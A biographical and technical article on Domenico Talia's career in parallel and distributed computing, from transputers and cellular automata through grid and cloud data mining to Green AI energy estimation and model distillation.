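# Domenico Talia: a career in parallel computing and public writing on algorithms and AI

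## From physics to parallel computing, 1985 to 2001

Domenico Talia is an Italian professor of computer engineering at the University of Calabria, in southern Italy. Talia works on large-scale computing, in which many processors or separate machines work on one problem and can analyse more data than a single computer could handle in reasonable time. A 2025 conference biography, Euro-Par's *Domenico Talia*, lists 10 books and more than 400 papers. Since 2018 Talia has also written about algorithms and AI for general readers, and in 2023 Talia publicly backed a call to pause the training of the strongest AI models. Training such a model is a very large parallel computation, so Talia brings specialist knowledge of at least that side of AI to these public arguments.

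Parallel computing means splitting one computation among several processors that work at the same time. Distributed computing means sharing a computation among separate machines that communicate over a network. The two overlap, because many parallel computers give each processor its own private memory, and the processors can then exchange data only by sending messages, much as separate machines do. (In other designs all the processors share one memory. Communication is easier there, but the programmer has to make sure that no processor reads a value before another has finished writing it.)

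Data mining, also called knowledge discovery, uses algorithms to find patterns in large collections of data. In *Models and Languages for Parallel Computation* (1998), Skillicorn and Talia counted it among the new uses that could justify buying a parallel machine, and gave the example of extracting consumers' spending patterns from credit card data.

### CRAI and ISI-CNR

Talia took a degree in physics at the University of Calabria and went into computing research immediately or soon after. Talia's English-language CV lists work at CRAI, the Consorzio per la Ricerca e le Applicazioni Informatiche (consortium for computing research and applications), from February 1985 to May 1996. According to *50 anni di informatica all'Università della Calabria* (Rullo, Saccà and Scarcello, 2022), the university founded CRAI in 1979 with Olivetti's research company, the IT firm Finsiel and the town of Rende.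 The Cassa per il Mezzogiorno, the Italian state's development fund for the south, financed it. CRAI had about 100 researchers in the 1980s and at first worked mainly on databases. Rullo and colleagues consider it a national reference point in computing, though all three teach at the university and are hardly neutral.

CRAI declined in the 1990s, as many of its researchers left for professorships and others founded small companies. Talia moved to ISI-CNR, an institute for systems and computing that Italy's National Research Council (CNR) had set up in 1994 on premises the university provided. Its research lines included tools for parallel processing and the modelling of complex systems, which broadly matched the work Talia was already doing. Talia's English CV gives the dates at ISI-CNR as June 1996 to June 2001, while *Curriculum Vitae*, an Italian document of April 2020, gives 1997 to 2001.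 The Italian entry refers to a fixed-term post of 38 months, so it may leave out an earlier arrangement.

Much of the early work concerned transputers, microprocessors with built-in communication links that engineers could wire together into one parallel machine. Messages between distant transputers had to pass through others, which created a risk of deadlock, where several messages each hold a link while waiting for one held by another, so none of them can move. *Publications of Domenico Talia* lists a 1992 paper by Talia, Mario Cannataro, E. Gallizzi and Giandomenico Spezzano on a routing algorithm that avoids this.

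The same group used transputers to run logic programs, with a system called PALM. In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules, and the system searches for a way to derive the answer. This search is naturally parallel, because different processors can try different rules that might establish the same goal, or work on separate parts of a goal. In 1993 Cannataro, Spezzano and Talia published a technical book in Italian on the subject, *Programmazione Logica e Architetture Parallele* (Logic Programming and Parallel Architectures).

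### Cellular automata and polluted soil

From about 1994 a different approach, the cellular automaton, took over. A cellular automaton is a lattice of cells that all update step by step, using the same rule and their neighbours' states. Spezzano explained in *A Cellular Automata Programming Environment for Computational Steering* that scientists find this useful because the behaviour of many natural systems arises from many simple parts that interact only locally, so the modeller can write the local rule and let the computer compute the overall behaviour.

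Cellular automata also suit parallel machines unusually well because the processors need to exchange little data. For example, a lattice of 1,000 by 1,000 cells can be divided into 10 strips of 100 rows, with one processor updating the 100,000 cells in each strip. If each cell depends only on the cells directly around it, a processor needs data from other strips only to update its top and bottom rows. An inner strip needs one row of 1,000 cells from the strip above and one from the strip below, so its processor receives 2,000 cells per step, or 2% of the number it updates. The ten processors can work independently for most of each step, then swap border cells before starting the next.

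This doesn't continue indefinitely. With 100 strips on the same lattice, each processor updates 10,000 cells but still has to import 2,000, or 20% of the number it updates. On a lattice of 10,000 by 10,000 cells, the figure for 100 processors would be 2% again. So the method works best on large problems, which are also the ones people want parallel machines for.

The CAMEL software (Cellular Automata environMent for systEms modeLing) did the cutting and swapping. *A Parallel Cellular-Automata Environment on Multicomputers for Computational Science* (Cannataro, 1995), which Talia co-wrote with five others, presented it on a transputer-based computer. The user wrote the rule for a single cell in CARPET, a language based on C, and could watch the simulation on screen and change its parameters during the run. Computer scientists, geologists, mathematicians and physicists used CAMEL to simulate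 landslides, lava flows from Mount Etna, motorway traffic and the cleaning of polluted soil.

The European research programme ESPRIT funded the soil work. The first project, CABOTO (Cellular Automata for the Bioremoval of Toxic Contaminants), ended in 1996, and COLOMBO followed. Both concerned bioremediation, in which bacteria break down the contaminants in soil. Kavoussanakis (1999) argued in *CAMELot* that a good model of the process could save time and money, because bioremediation is cheaper than other clean-up methods but still expensive, and its results are hard to forecast. Yet very few companies in the business used one. COLOMBO's partners, among them British, Italian and German companies, planned to cover more contaminants than CABOTO had and to test the models in the field.

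Kavoussanakis worked at the Edinburgh Parallel Computing Centre, which joined for COLOMBO and rewrote most of the code as CAMELot, a version that could run on many kinds of computer. If each processor holds a single strip, as in the ten-strip example above, one or two processors do all the work when pollution or lava occupies only one corner of the lattice. CABOTO had solved this by cutting the lattice into broad bands and giving every processor an equal slice of each band, and CAMELot kept the method. With five bands in the same example, each processor would hold five strips of 20 rows, scattered over the lattice. It would still have 100,000 cells, but it would import about 10,000 border cells per step instead of 2,000. Spreading the work more evenly therefore requires more communication, and the right number of bands depends on the problem. CAMELot could also skip a strip in which nothing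 had changed, if the rule had no random element and the incoming border cells were also unchanged.

According to ICAR-CNR, the institute that later absorbed ISI-CNR, the only parallel setting a CAMELot user had to specify was the number of processors. This is the developers' own account, and Kavoussanakis described the design without reporting any running times. There is some evidence that the models outlived the project. Andretta (2003), in *The Use of Pollutants Fate Simulation Models in the Risk Analysis*, adopted a cellular automaton model from COLOMBO to assess the risks of polluted soil.

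### The 1998 survey of programming models

By the late 1990s parallel computing was about 20 years old and still a small part of the computer market. Talia published a short piece, "Parallel Computation Still Not Ready for the Mainstream", in 1997, and his survey with David Skillicorn, of Queen's University in Canada, appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys* the following year. Skillicorn and Talia listed several causes of the field's small market share, including immature theory and manufacturers' preference for the small scientific market over the larger commercial one. They emphasized poor portability most. Moving an ordinary program to another single-processor computer changes its speed by a constant factor, but moving a parallel program to a different family of machine can change its running time tenfold, and its owner may have to rebuild it from scratch, perhaps every five years.

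Their remedy was a better programming model, meaning the simplified picture of the machine that a programmer works with (every programming language supplies one). They asked six things of a good model:

- It should be easy to program, and so hide most of the detail of parallel execution.
- It should come with a method for building correct software, since testing can cover only a tiny part of what a parallel program might do.
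- Programs should move between different parallel machines without significant changes.
- Ordinary programmers should be able to learn it.
- It should guarantee reasonable performance on a useful range of machines.
- A programmer should be able to work out the cost of a program, chiefly its running time, from the text, the size of the input and a few facts about the machine.

The case for hiding detail is that a parallel program can have too many possible interactions for anyone to track by hand. A program on 100 processors might have 300 threads (separate strands of execution) active at once, since each processor switches among several to avoid idle waiting. Any thread may communicate with any other, so there are up to 300², or 90,000, possible interactions at a given moment.

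Guaranteed performance is a competing requirement. Suppose a computation keeps *p* processors busy for time *t*, so its total work is *pt*. On a machine whose network capacity grows only in proportion to the number of processors, messages can clog the network. In the worst case, the work rises to *ptd*, where *d* is the network's diameter, the largest number of links that a message must cross between any two processors. For 100 processors in a 10 by 10 grid, *d* is 18, so a program with unrestricted communication could take about 18 times as long as it should. Networks whose capacity grows faster avoid this slowdown, but they take up a growing share of the hardware as the machine gets bigger. Skillicorn and Talia concluded that a model can guarantee performance, and let the programmer predict it, only if the program's thread structure is fixed in advance and the model limits how much the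 threads communicate.

They then ranked existing models by how much the programmer must specify. Besides recognising that there is parallelism, the programmer may have to divide the work into threads, place the threads on processors, arrange communication, and synchronise the threads, which means making sure that they have reached the same point when they need to.

| What the programmer specifies | What the system works out | Examples |
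|---|---|---|
| Nothing about parallelism | All of it | Haskell, PALM, CARPET |
| Where parallelism is possible | Division, placement, communication, synchronisation | PARLOG, data-parallel Fortran |
| Also the division into threads | Placement, communication, synchronisation | BSP, LogP |
| Also the placement | Communication, synchronisation | Linda |
| Also the communication | Synchronisation | Actors |
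| Everything | Nothing | MPI, Occam |

Two of Talia's projects appear in the top row. PALM creates threads while searching for an answer, so Skillicorn and Talia judged that such logic systems could not offer usable cost estimates and would struggle to guarantee performance. CARPET belongs to the small group with a fixed structure and limited communication because, as in the strips example, each processor exchanges a known number of border cells with known neighbours at every step. The later CAMELot combined the two ends of the table because its users wrote in CARPET while its engine ran on MPI, a message-passing standard that requires the programmer to specify everything.

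CARPET achieves this position by giving up generality. It works for problems that fit a regular lattice of locally interacting cells, which excludes much computing, including most commercial software. The ranking is also based on analysis rather than measured speeds, and one of its two authors had helped to develop CARPET. The authors called the sixth requirement the most contentious, because making a program's resource use predictable would mean that compilers (the programs that translate code for the machine) must not optimise the code, and most people writing parallel software wanted the opposite.

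In 1999 Spezzano and Talia collected the cellular work in a second Italian technical book, *Calcolo Parallelo, Automi Cellulari e Modelli per Sistemi Complessi* (Parallel Computing, Cellular Automata and Models for Complex Systems). Data mining was by then becoming a separate subject for Talia, who published an Italian survey of its concepts and algorithms with C. Pizzuti the same year and spoke about where to find parallelism in data mining techniques at a workshop in Cancún in May 2000. In April 2001, shortly before becoming a professor at the University of Calabria, Talia taught a tutorial on parallel and distributed data mining in San Francisco with the computer scientist Mohammed J. Zaki.

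## Grids, a professorship and a research institute, 2001 to 2014

Talia became full professor of computer engineering at the University of Calabria in July 2001. For the next decade, Talia's main research subject was the grid, which links computers and data owned by different institutions so that users can use them as one system. Talia was already interested in grids before the appointment, and the English CV lists a talk on knowledge discovery on the grid in Hong Kong in December 2000.

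### University and CNR posts

From late 2003 to January 2009 Talia ran the university's doctoral programme in systems and computer engineering. For about the last six months, according to the Italian CV, Talia also directed a wider doctoral school that included mathematics and operations research.

Talia was also a research associate at ICAR-CNR from January 2004 and its director from January 2009 to August 2014. ICAR, the Istituto di Calcolo e Reti ad Alte Prestazioni, is the CNR's institute for high-performance computing and networking, with headquarters at Rende and branches in Naples and Palermo. Its researchers work on large-scale computing and on the data analysis and intelligent software that need it. The works by Talia that the CNR has registered include guidelines for using cloud computing in Italian health care, software that checks the medical knowledge in clinical decision systems,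 and measurements of the energy that data mining uses on mobile devices.

Both CVs list the professorship as continuing throughout the directorship. The two employers have the same street address. Talia chaired the university's ICT centre from early 2014 to early 2017. Later that year he became an honorary professor at Amity University in India and an adjunct professor at Fuzhou University in China.

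### Data at several institutions

Most parallel data mining around 2001 was designed for data held in one place. Talia had worked on this kind too, including P-AutoClass, a parallel program for grouping the records in large data sets. But a bank may keep its records at branches across a continent, and the genetic data a biologist needs may be split among several laboratories. The obvious solution is to copy everything to one site and analyse it there.

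Copying 250 GB of data over a link that carries 1 gigabit per second takes 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes, even if nobody else is using the link. A model learned from the data might take up 10 MB, which can be sent in 0.08 seconds. So it makes sense to send the analysis to the data and bring back only the result, provided that the site holding the data has a computer that can do the work.

In *How Distributed Data Mining Tasks can Thrive as Knowledge Services* (2010), Talia and Paolo Trunfio, a colleague at Calabria who co-wrote much of the grid work, gave privacy as another reason, since the records never leave their owner. A hospital, for example, could take part in a joint study without handing over its patients' files. This protection is only partial, because a very detailed model can reveal individual records, as when one branch of a decision tree describes a single patient.

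Accuracy also suffers, because the sites' separate results have to be combined. In *How Distributed Data Mining Tasks can Thrive as Services on Grids*, Talia and Trunfio (2007) showed a workflow that runs several data mining services in parallel and merges their outputs by voting. Voting isn't equivalent to analysing the pooled data. If a fraud is visible only in a customer's combined transactions from two branches, neither branch's model will find it.

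### The Knowledge Grid

Cannataro and Talia's *Knowledge Grid* (2003) sets out a general design for this kind of analysis, with three layers. The bottom layer is existing grid software, the Globus Toolkit, which checks users' identities, moves files and starts programs on remote machines. The core layer keeps a directory of what is available and assigns work to machines. The high-level layer holds the services analysts use directly.

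Take a bank with loan records at three branches, and an analyst who wants rules for predicting which borrowers will default. The analysis would go roughly as follows:

1. **Finding the data.** The data access service searches the directory for suitable tables. The directory holds only descriptions, such as location, format and availability. The records themselves stay where they are until an analysis needs them, and the service can then filter or convert them.
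2. **Finding the tools.** A second service searches for data mining programs. Anyone who wants to share a program publishes a description of its algorithm, its input and output formats and the resources it needs.
3. **Planning.** The planning service takes the analyst's chosen data and programs and generates several execution plans. Each plan is a graph of which data flows into which program and where the output goes. One might copy all the records to a single fast computer, while another runs the program at every branch and merges the results.
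4. **Running the plan.** The allocation service, in the core layer, matches the plan to actual machines, given the response time the analyst wants and the processing power, storage and bandwidth on offer. It translates the plan into requests that Globus can carry out on each machine, then coordinates the run.
5. **Returning the results.** The presentation service displays the rules and stores them, with a description in the directory. Another analyst can then find them and use them as input. The system also stores the plan, so the bank can repeat the analysis next month on new records.

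Cannataro and Talia had built a prototype of the main components with a graphical interface, VEGA, in which users connected programs to data sources. They considered the Knowledge Grid one of the first such systems not tied to a particular field. For example, the American system ADaM already mined data from four sites in parallel, but only for hydrology.

They reported no running times, though, and step 4 looks like the hard part, because choosing well between plans requires knowing how long each will take. Skillicorn and Talia had argued in 1998 that running time is difficult to predict even for one parallel program on one machine. Here the programs came from third parties, the machines belonged to other institutions, and the running time of a data mining algorithm can depend heavily on the data. It was probably sensible, then, to make the planner only semi-automatic.

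By October 2007 the group was rebuilding the Knowledge Grid as a set of web services, programs that other programs call over the network through a standard interface. An ordinary web service may keep no record of a request after answering it, which does not suit an analysis that runs for hours in stages, each using the results of the one before. The group therefore used a newer standard, the Web Services Resource Framework (WSRF), which lets a service keep a record of each job between requests.

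Talia and Trunfio wanted services at four levels: single steps such as filtering, single tasks such as classification, patterns that combine results from several sites, and complete applications. Developers could build each level from the ones below. One system let users start an analysis from a mobile phone and read the result there, in pieces small enough for the screen.

### Weka4WS

Weka4WS was a narrower tool, and the group published measurements of it. Weka is a widely used free collection of data mining algorithms that runs on a single computer. Weka4WS kept Weka's screens but let the user send the analysis to another machine on the grid. Every algorithm in the Weka library was available remotely. At the time, there were 71 for classification, 5 for clustering (grouping similar records) and 2 for finding association rules (for example, that customers who buy one product tend to buy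 another).

In *Weka4WS* (2005), Talia, Trunfio and Verta timed each of the seven steps in running a remote job to see how much time the web service machinery wasted. The user's computer first asks the remote service to create a record for the job, asks to be notified of the result, and submits the task. The remote machine then downloads the data, runs the algorithm and sends back the model. Finally, the user's computer tells the service to delete the record.

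They drew ten samples from a public census data set, ranging from 1,700 records (0.5 MB) to 17,000 (5 MB), and used the Expectation Maximization clustering algorithm to sort the records in each sample into 10 groups. They ran each sample 20 times over a fast local network and 20 times over a slow long-distance link, and averaged the results for each network. The table gives the times in seconds for the smallest and largest samples.

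| | Local, 0.5 MB | Local, 5 MB | Long-distance, 0.5 MB | Long-distance, 5 MB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading the data | 0.2 | 0.7 | 14.6 | 132.5 |
| Running the algorithm | 107.5 | 1,026.6 | 110.4 | 1,044.6 |
| The other five steps | 4.1 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Total | 111.8 | 1,031.2 | 130.5 | 1,182.7 |

The five web service steps take 4 to 6 seconds whatever the size of the data, so their share of the total time falls as the job grows, to about 0.4% for the largest sample on the local network. Download time, however, grows in proportion to the data, as clustering time does, so it stays at about 11% of the total on the long-distance link. At that link's speed, the 250 GB in the earlier example would take about 77 days to copy, and the 10 MB model would take less than five minutes.

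Talia and colleagues concluded that the web service mechanisms were efficient. I think that's right for this job, but the slow algorithm helped a lot. Expectation Maximization needed almost two minutes for 1,700 records. If a faster algorithm had finished in two seconds, the same 4 seconds of overhead would have been about two thirds of the total. On the other hand, the data started on the user's own computer and had to be downloaded to the remote machine. The approach is intended for data that is already there, which needs no download.

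The test also used only one remote machine at a time, so it measured the overhead of running an analysis remotely, not the benefit of using many machines at once. Weka4WS did allow a user to start several analyses in parallel on different machines.

The same three researchers described a later version, built on Globus Toolkit 4, in the journal article *The Weka4WS framework for distributed data mining in service-oriented Grids* (2008). In Talia and Trunfio's summary, tests again showed low overhead on large data sets. The group's laboratory, SCALab, released the software and fixed practical problems. According to SCALab's *New Weka4WS version 2.1* (2008), version 2.0 let a user behind a firewall check for results every 10 seconds, because the remote machine couldn't always deliver them. Version 2.1 stopped sending the same data twice when two algorithms on one machine needed it.

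### Finding resources without a central directory

Each machine in the Knowledge Grid kept the descriptions of its own tools, so anyone looking for a tool had to know which machines to ask. A single central index is simple, but it has to handle every update and query, and if it fails, no one can search. Talia's group turned to peer-to-peer methods, made popular by file sharing, in which the machines search among themselves.

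The crudest way to search a grid is flooding, where each machine passes the query to its neighbours, which pass it to theirs. On a grid of 100 institutions with 100 machines each, one query could reach all 10,000 machines. In a super-peer network, one machine at each institution, the super-peer, keeps the index for the other 99, so a query has to reach at most 100 super-peers. Talia's publication list includes a 2005 conference paper on this design, written with Carlo Mastroianni and Oreste Verta, that won a best paper award. The paper's evidence came from simulation.

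A distributed hash table uses a formula to turn each resource's name into a number and assigns each machine a range of numbers, so a query can be routed straight towards the right machine. In common designs this takes at most about 14 hops among 10,000 machines. But the searcher has to know the exact name, and grid users more often want something like "any idle machine with at least 2 GB of memory".

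Talia's later work therefore combined hash tables with dynamic querying. The search first queries a few machines, estimates from their responses how rare the resource is, and queries more only if necessary. The hash table's structure keeps the query from reaching the same machine twice. The method contacts far fewer machines when the resource is common, but if only one machine in 10,000 has it, the search may still have to reach most of them.

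### CoreGRID and XtreemOS

Much of this work took place within CoreGRID, a European research network on grid and peer-to-peer computing. The research consortium ERCIM led the network, which started in September 2004 and lasted 48 months, according to CoreGRID's *Final Activity Report*. The plans listed in CORDIS, the European Union's research database, included 119 permanent researchers and 165 doctoral students from 42 institutions. Talia sat on the executive committee and led work package 2.

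This was very likely the Institute on Knowledge and Data Management, one of CoreGRID's six research institutes. Talia co-edited a 2007 book with almost the same name, lectured on the subject at the CoreGRID summer school in Budapest that year, and co-wrote the institute's white paper (Arenas, Bilas and colleagues, 2008).

The European Commission gave CoreGRID €8.2 million over four years, according to CORDIS's *Two years of CoreGRID*. That is about €49,000 a year for each of the original 42 institutions, or roughly €7,200 per researcher. CoreGRID therefore can't have paid for much of the research, and its main use was presumably to get researchers who already had salaries to work together. By the end it had grown to 46 institutions. When the funding stopped in August 2008, CORDIS (2008) announced that CoreGRID would continue as an ERCIM working group on grid and service computing.

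Talia also took part in XtreemOS, another European project, though the CV gives no particular role. XtreemOS was a version of the Linux operating system for virtual organisations, which are groups of people from different institutions who pool machines and data for a shared purpose. It built support for sharing into the operating system itself, whereas Globus is a separate layer that administrators install on top. He was also on the Commission's expert panel on next-generation grids and worked on GRID.IT, a project which the Italian research ministry funded.

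### Editorial work

Talia has been an editor of computing journals since the late 1990s. These are the main appointments in the English CV, which dates from about 2020:

| Journal | Years |
|---|---|
| *Scalable Computing: Practice and Experience* | from 1998 |
| *Future Generation Computer Systems* | from 1999 |
| *International Journal of Web and Grid Services* | from 2004 |
| *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering* | 2005 to 2009 |
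| *IEEE Transactions on Computers* | 2011 to 2014 |
| *IEEE Transactions on Cloud Computing* | 2014 to 2018 |
| *Journal of Cloud Computing* | from 2014 |
| *IEEE Transactions on Parallel and Distributed Systems* | from 2018 |
| *ACM Computing Surveys* | from 2020 |

The entries without an end date were current in about 2020. Some have probably ended since, because Talia's three completed terms at IEEE journals lasted three or four years each. Talia's longest connection is with *Future Generation Computer Systems*, where Talia also guest-edited special issues on cellular automata (1999), grids (2002), peer-to-peer computing (2004), energy efficiency (2012) and data streams (2019).

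### What became of grids

In 2003 Cannataro and Talia called grids the most promising basis for large distributed applications, and expected industry and commerce to adopt them in the near future. Companies did start to use computing over the network, but mostly from commercial clouds, which rent out processing power and storage on demand. A cloud customer needs an account with one company and a way to pay, while an institution joining a grid has to install compatible software and agree with the other members on who may use which resources.

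The titles of Talia's invited talks date the change fairly precisely. The first to mention clouds is from April 2010, and the last to mention grids is from the summer of 2011. Talia and Trunfio still thought in 2010 that clouds might speed up the grid's development into an open platform for knowledge services. In practice clouds took over most of the business use they had hoped for, while grids survived mainly in science, where institutions already share data. (Particle physicists still use one for the results from CERN's Large Hadron Collider.)

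Weka4WS became outdated quickly because it depended on one generation of grid software. When a user couldn't install Globus Toolkit 4.0.8 on recent versions of Linux, SCALab replied that Weka4WS was very unlikely to work with later releases. The idea of offering data mining as services that users combine into workflows lasted longer, and by 2012 Talia was presenting a version for Microsoft's Azure cloud. The privacy argument applied less well to the cloud, since a company using a public cloud usually has to copy its data to the provider first.

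## Clouds, exascale machines and Green AI, 2010 to 2026

In a commercial cloud, renting 16 machines for one hour usually costs about the same as renting one for 16 hours. If an analysis can be split into 16 equal, independent parts, the user can get the result 16 times sooner for about the same price. Few analyses can be split that way, so in much of his cloud research Talia looked for the parts that could run at the same time.

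The first cloud chapter listed in SCALab's *Publications* dates from 2010 and covers MapReduce, a method that splits a large data set into pieces, runs the same operation on each piece and merges the results. Usually one master machine assigns the work, and a job can fail if that machine does. Fabrizio Marozzo, Talia and Trunfio used peer-to-peer methods to let other machines take over.

In "Clouds for Scalable Big Data Analytics", a 2013 article in the magazine *Computer*, Talia described three levels at which a provider could offer data analysis: a finished application, a platform on which developers build their own, or bare virtual machines (software that behaves like a separate computer, so one physical server can host several). Users do the least work with a finished application but have the most freedom with bare virtual machines.

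### Drawing an analysis as a workflow

The group's main cloud system, the Data Mining Cloud Framework, combined the first two levels. Marozzo, Talia and Trunfio described it in a 2018 journal article. Suppose an analyst wants to predict flight delays and needs to know which of 16 settings of a learning algorithm works best:

1. **Drawing.** In a web browser, the analyst places icons for data sets and programs and joins them with arrows. One program prepares the flight records, 16 copies of the algorithm learn from them, and a last program compares the 16 models. A single icon can represent all 16 copies.
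2. **Queueing.** The system turns each program into a task and reads the arrows to see which tasks need the output of others. Only the preparation task has its input ready, so it alone enters the queue.
3. **Running.** An idle virtual machine takes the task, copies the input from cloud storage, runs the program and writes the output back.
4. **Releasing.** That output was all the 16 learning tasks were waiting for, so they enter the queue together and idle machines take one each. The comparison has to wait until all 16 have finished.

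The system determines from the arrows what should run in parallel, without the analyst specifying it. This places the system near the top of Skillicorn and Talia's 1998 ranking.

If preparation takes 10 minutes, each of the 16 learning tasks 30 and the comparison 5, one machine needs 495 minutes. Eight machines do the learning in two rounds and finish in 75 minutes. Twelve also need two rounds, so they are no faster. Sixteen finish in 45 minutes, a speed-up of 11, and any more would sit idle. A customer who rents all 16 throughout pays for 12 machine-hours, about 45% more than the 8.25 needed with one machine.

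These figures exclude the time spent copying data to and from storage. In 2017 the group and Spanish colleagues published a scheduling method that took account of where each task's data was, a concern dating from the grid years. The group had also added JS4Cloud, a scripting language for users who preferred writing workflows to drawing them.

### Three companies

Talia was involved in three companies that grew out of research at Rende. Exeura, which dates from the early 2000s, sold software for data mining and managing company documents.

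Eco4Cloud followed about a decade later and aimed to reduce the electricity that data centres use. An idle server still draws much of the power of a busy one, so packing the virtual machines onto fewer servers and putting the rest to sleep saves energy. Suppose a server draws 150 watts when idle and 250 at full load, rising evenly in between. Ten servers at 20% load draw 1,700 watts, while three servers at 67% load do the same work for 650. If demand rises suddenly, the running servers may be overloaded before the others wake up.

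DtoK Lab, which Talia co-founded, is closest to the cloud research. Its service Nubytics, described in a 2016 conference paper, let customers upload data, train a predictive model and apply it to new cases without managing machines.

### Exascale computing

An exascale computer performs about a billion billion operations per second. If each processor core performs 10 billion, the machine needs 100 million cores, and a program in which they all exchange data will spend most of its time waiting.

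Talia worked on this problem in ASPIDE, a European project that began in 2018. Its programming model, DCEx, divides a program into blocks of data, each with its own threads. It limits what threads share, keeps most of their data private, and runs them close to where that data is stored. CARPET had restricted communication in a similar way, but only for lattices of cells, while DCEx was meant for data analysis more generally. The project's researchers published the model in 2020 and a further paper in 2022.

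The size of the blocks matters too. If they are too large, there are too few to keep every processor busy, and if they are too small, the overhead of managing so many dominates. In 2024 Talia and colleagues in Calabria and Barcelona published a method that uses machine learning to estimate a good size.

### FAIR and its "green-aware" spoke

Since 2023 much of Talia's work has belonged to FAIR (Future Artificial Intelligence Research), Italy's national AI research partnership. According to FBK Magazine's *For a Human-Centered AI* (2025), the Italian research ministry gave it €114.5 million from the post-pandemic recovery plan, and it involves 350 researchers and 25 public and private partners. The University of Catania's *FAIR* lists an official duration of 40 months, so the funding comes to about €98,000 per researcher per year. That is more than 13 times as much as in CoreGRID, so FAIR could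 pay for the research itself.

A central foundation manages the programme, and ten "spokes", each led by one institution, do the research. The University of Calabria leads Spoke 9, on "green-aware" AI, and works on it with ICAR-CNR. Francesco Scarcello of the university coordinates the spoke. ICAR-CNR's *FAIR_Spoke 9* lists Clara Pizzuti, who wrote the 1999 data mining survey with Talia, as the coordinator at ICAR-CNR.

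The spoke's name covers two aims. Cantini, Ferragina and colleagues (2025), in *2nd Workshop on Green-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, call them "AI for Green", using AI to help the environment, for example by managing energy better, and "Green for AI", reducing the energy that AI uses. Talia's part mostly concerns the second aim and belongs to work package 9.3, Green AI, one of six in the spoke.

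Morabito (2025), in *What is missing in the current AI revolution*, reproduces the slides with which Talia presented the package. Its aim is machine learning that gets by with little data and little computing power. It is meant to do so by using what experts already know about a subject, by estimating how much energy devices consume, and by combining learned models with explicit rules and symbols. There are four tasks:

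- **9.3.1** covers machine learning for energy-efficient data analysis, and includes the work of Talia's own group.
- **9.3.2** covers "informed" machine learning, which builds existing knowledge into the training. Pontieri, Sabatino and Scala (2025), in *AI for sustainability should be sustainable in its own*, report methods that select the most useful training examples, and others that learn from users' feedback or earlier models.
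- **9.3.3**, at Reggio Calabria, covers medical AI. One model there learned to tell from brain signals which arm movement a person was about to make, and the researchers then retrained only its last layer, on a few examples, to recognise the opening and closing of a hand.
- **9.3.4**, at Catanzaro, covers bioinformatics.

Talia also chaired the Green AI session at the spoke's March 2025 workshop in Rende, according to the programme (FAIR, 2025). He clearly has a prominent role in the package and may well lead it, but neither the slides nor the programme names a leader.

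### Estimating energy on a small device

Grids and clouds moved data analysis onto other people's machines, and edge computing moves some of it back to phones, sensors and small computers near where the data is produced. Private data can then stay where it is, as in the grid projects, but these devices may have little memory and run on batteries. Developers therefore need to know beforehand whether an analysis will fit in memory and how much energy it will use.

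*Towards Interpretable Energy Estimation for Edge AI Applications* (2025), by Riccardo Cantini, Alessio Orsino, Talia and Trunfio, proposed a way to predict how much energy these applications use. The method divides the energy into three parts, for computation, data access and communication, and predicts each from something measurable. Cantini has been a researcher at the university since July 2023, with Talia as his scientific supervisor.

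The first experiments used one Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer with 4 GB of memory, so there was no communication to count. The group ran common learning algorithms on artificial data sets of many shapes, and recorded running times and cache misses (the occasions when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory). They measured the actual energy with a multimeter. A model trained on these records then predicts time and misses for a new job, and the energy estimate is

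energy = 3.2 watts × running time + 1 nanojoule × cache misses.

A separate model first rejects jobs that would run out of memory or time, and a third component shows how much each feature of the job contributed to each prediction.

For example, the system rejected a logistic regression on 750,000 rows and 692 columns for lack of memory, and listed the size of the data set as the main reason. At the usual 8 bytes each, the data set's 519 million numbers take up 4.2 GB. The system rejected a support vector machine on 3.4 million rows as too slow, mainly because of the number of rows. It accepted a random forest on 293,139 rows, which it predicted would take 398.6 seconds and cause 6.06 billion cache misses.

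For the random forest, the formula gives about 1,276 joules for computation and 6 for cache misses. Memory access therefore makes up only 0.5% of the estimate, and in practice the method predicts running time and multiplies it by a constant. Cantini and colleagues suggest that better use of the cache could save energy here. If so, nearly all of the saving would come from a shorter run, because each miss makes the processor wait.

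Predicting running time was also the hard part of planning on the Knowledge Grid. It is easier here because the machine is always the same and the algorithms are known. *Advancing Green and Fair AI* (Belcastro, Cantini and colleagues, 2025) describes the predictions as highly accurate. A different board would need new measurements, though, and using several devices on a network would add a part of the problem that the experiment left out.

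### Shrinking a language model

The other way to save energy is to use a smaller model. In knowledge distillation, a small "student" model learns from the probabilities produced by a large "teacher" model as well as from the correct labels. A teacher's rating of a tweet about a company as 70% positive, 25% neutral and 5% negative contains more information than the label "positive".

Cantini, Orsino and Talia (2024), in *Xai-driven knowledge distillation of large language models for efficient deployment*, added the teacher's reasons. Their method, DiXtill, calculates how much each word influenced the teacher's answer and penalises the student for giving weight to different words. The quantity that training minimises is

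*L* = (1 − α) *L*(labels) + α [*L*(teacher's answers) + *L*(teacher's reasons)].

They set α to 0.9, so the correct labels have a weight of only 0.1. The last term is zero when the student's word weights are in the same proportions as the teacher's and rises to 1 when they are exactly opposed.

The teacher was FinBERT, a model for financial text with 110 million parameters, and the student was an older, simpler type of network with fewer than a million. Both classified tweets about finance as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral. The dataset had 9,938 tweets for training and 2,486 for testing. The table compares DiXtill with quantization, which stores the teacher's numbers less precisely, and with pruning, which here removed half of the teacher's attention heads (the components that relate words to one another).

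| | Size reduction | Speed-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (439 MB) | none | none | 85.5% |
| Quantization | 2.4 times | 1.5 times | 85.2% |
| Pruning | 1.2 times | 2.2 times | lowest of the three methods |
| DiXtill student (3.45 MB) | 127 times | 8.7 times | 84.3% |

The same small network reached 80.2% with no teacher and 82.7% with ordinary distillation. Copying the reasons added a modest 1.6 percentage points over ordinary distillation, or about 40 test tweets, on one data set. Most of the reduction in size and time comes from using a tiny student, which ordinary distillation would also allow.

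The term "large language models" in the title is also a stretch. GPT-3, from 2020, has about 1,600 times as many parameters as FinBERT, and the student model can do only one narrow job. For that job, though, a 3.45 MB model is plainly the better choice for a phone.

If a device draws 15 watts and takes 40 milliseconds per answer, each answer uses 0.6 joules, and a million answers use about 0.17 kWh. A model 8.7 times faster, at the same power, would need about 0.02 kWh. The saving would barely change an electricity bill, but it would greatly extend battery life. A 15 watt-hour battery, roughly a phone's, would last for 90,000 answers with the slower model and about 780,000 with the faster one.

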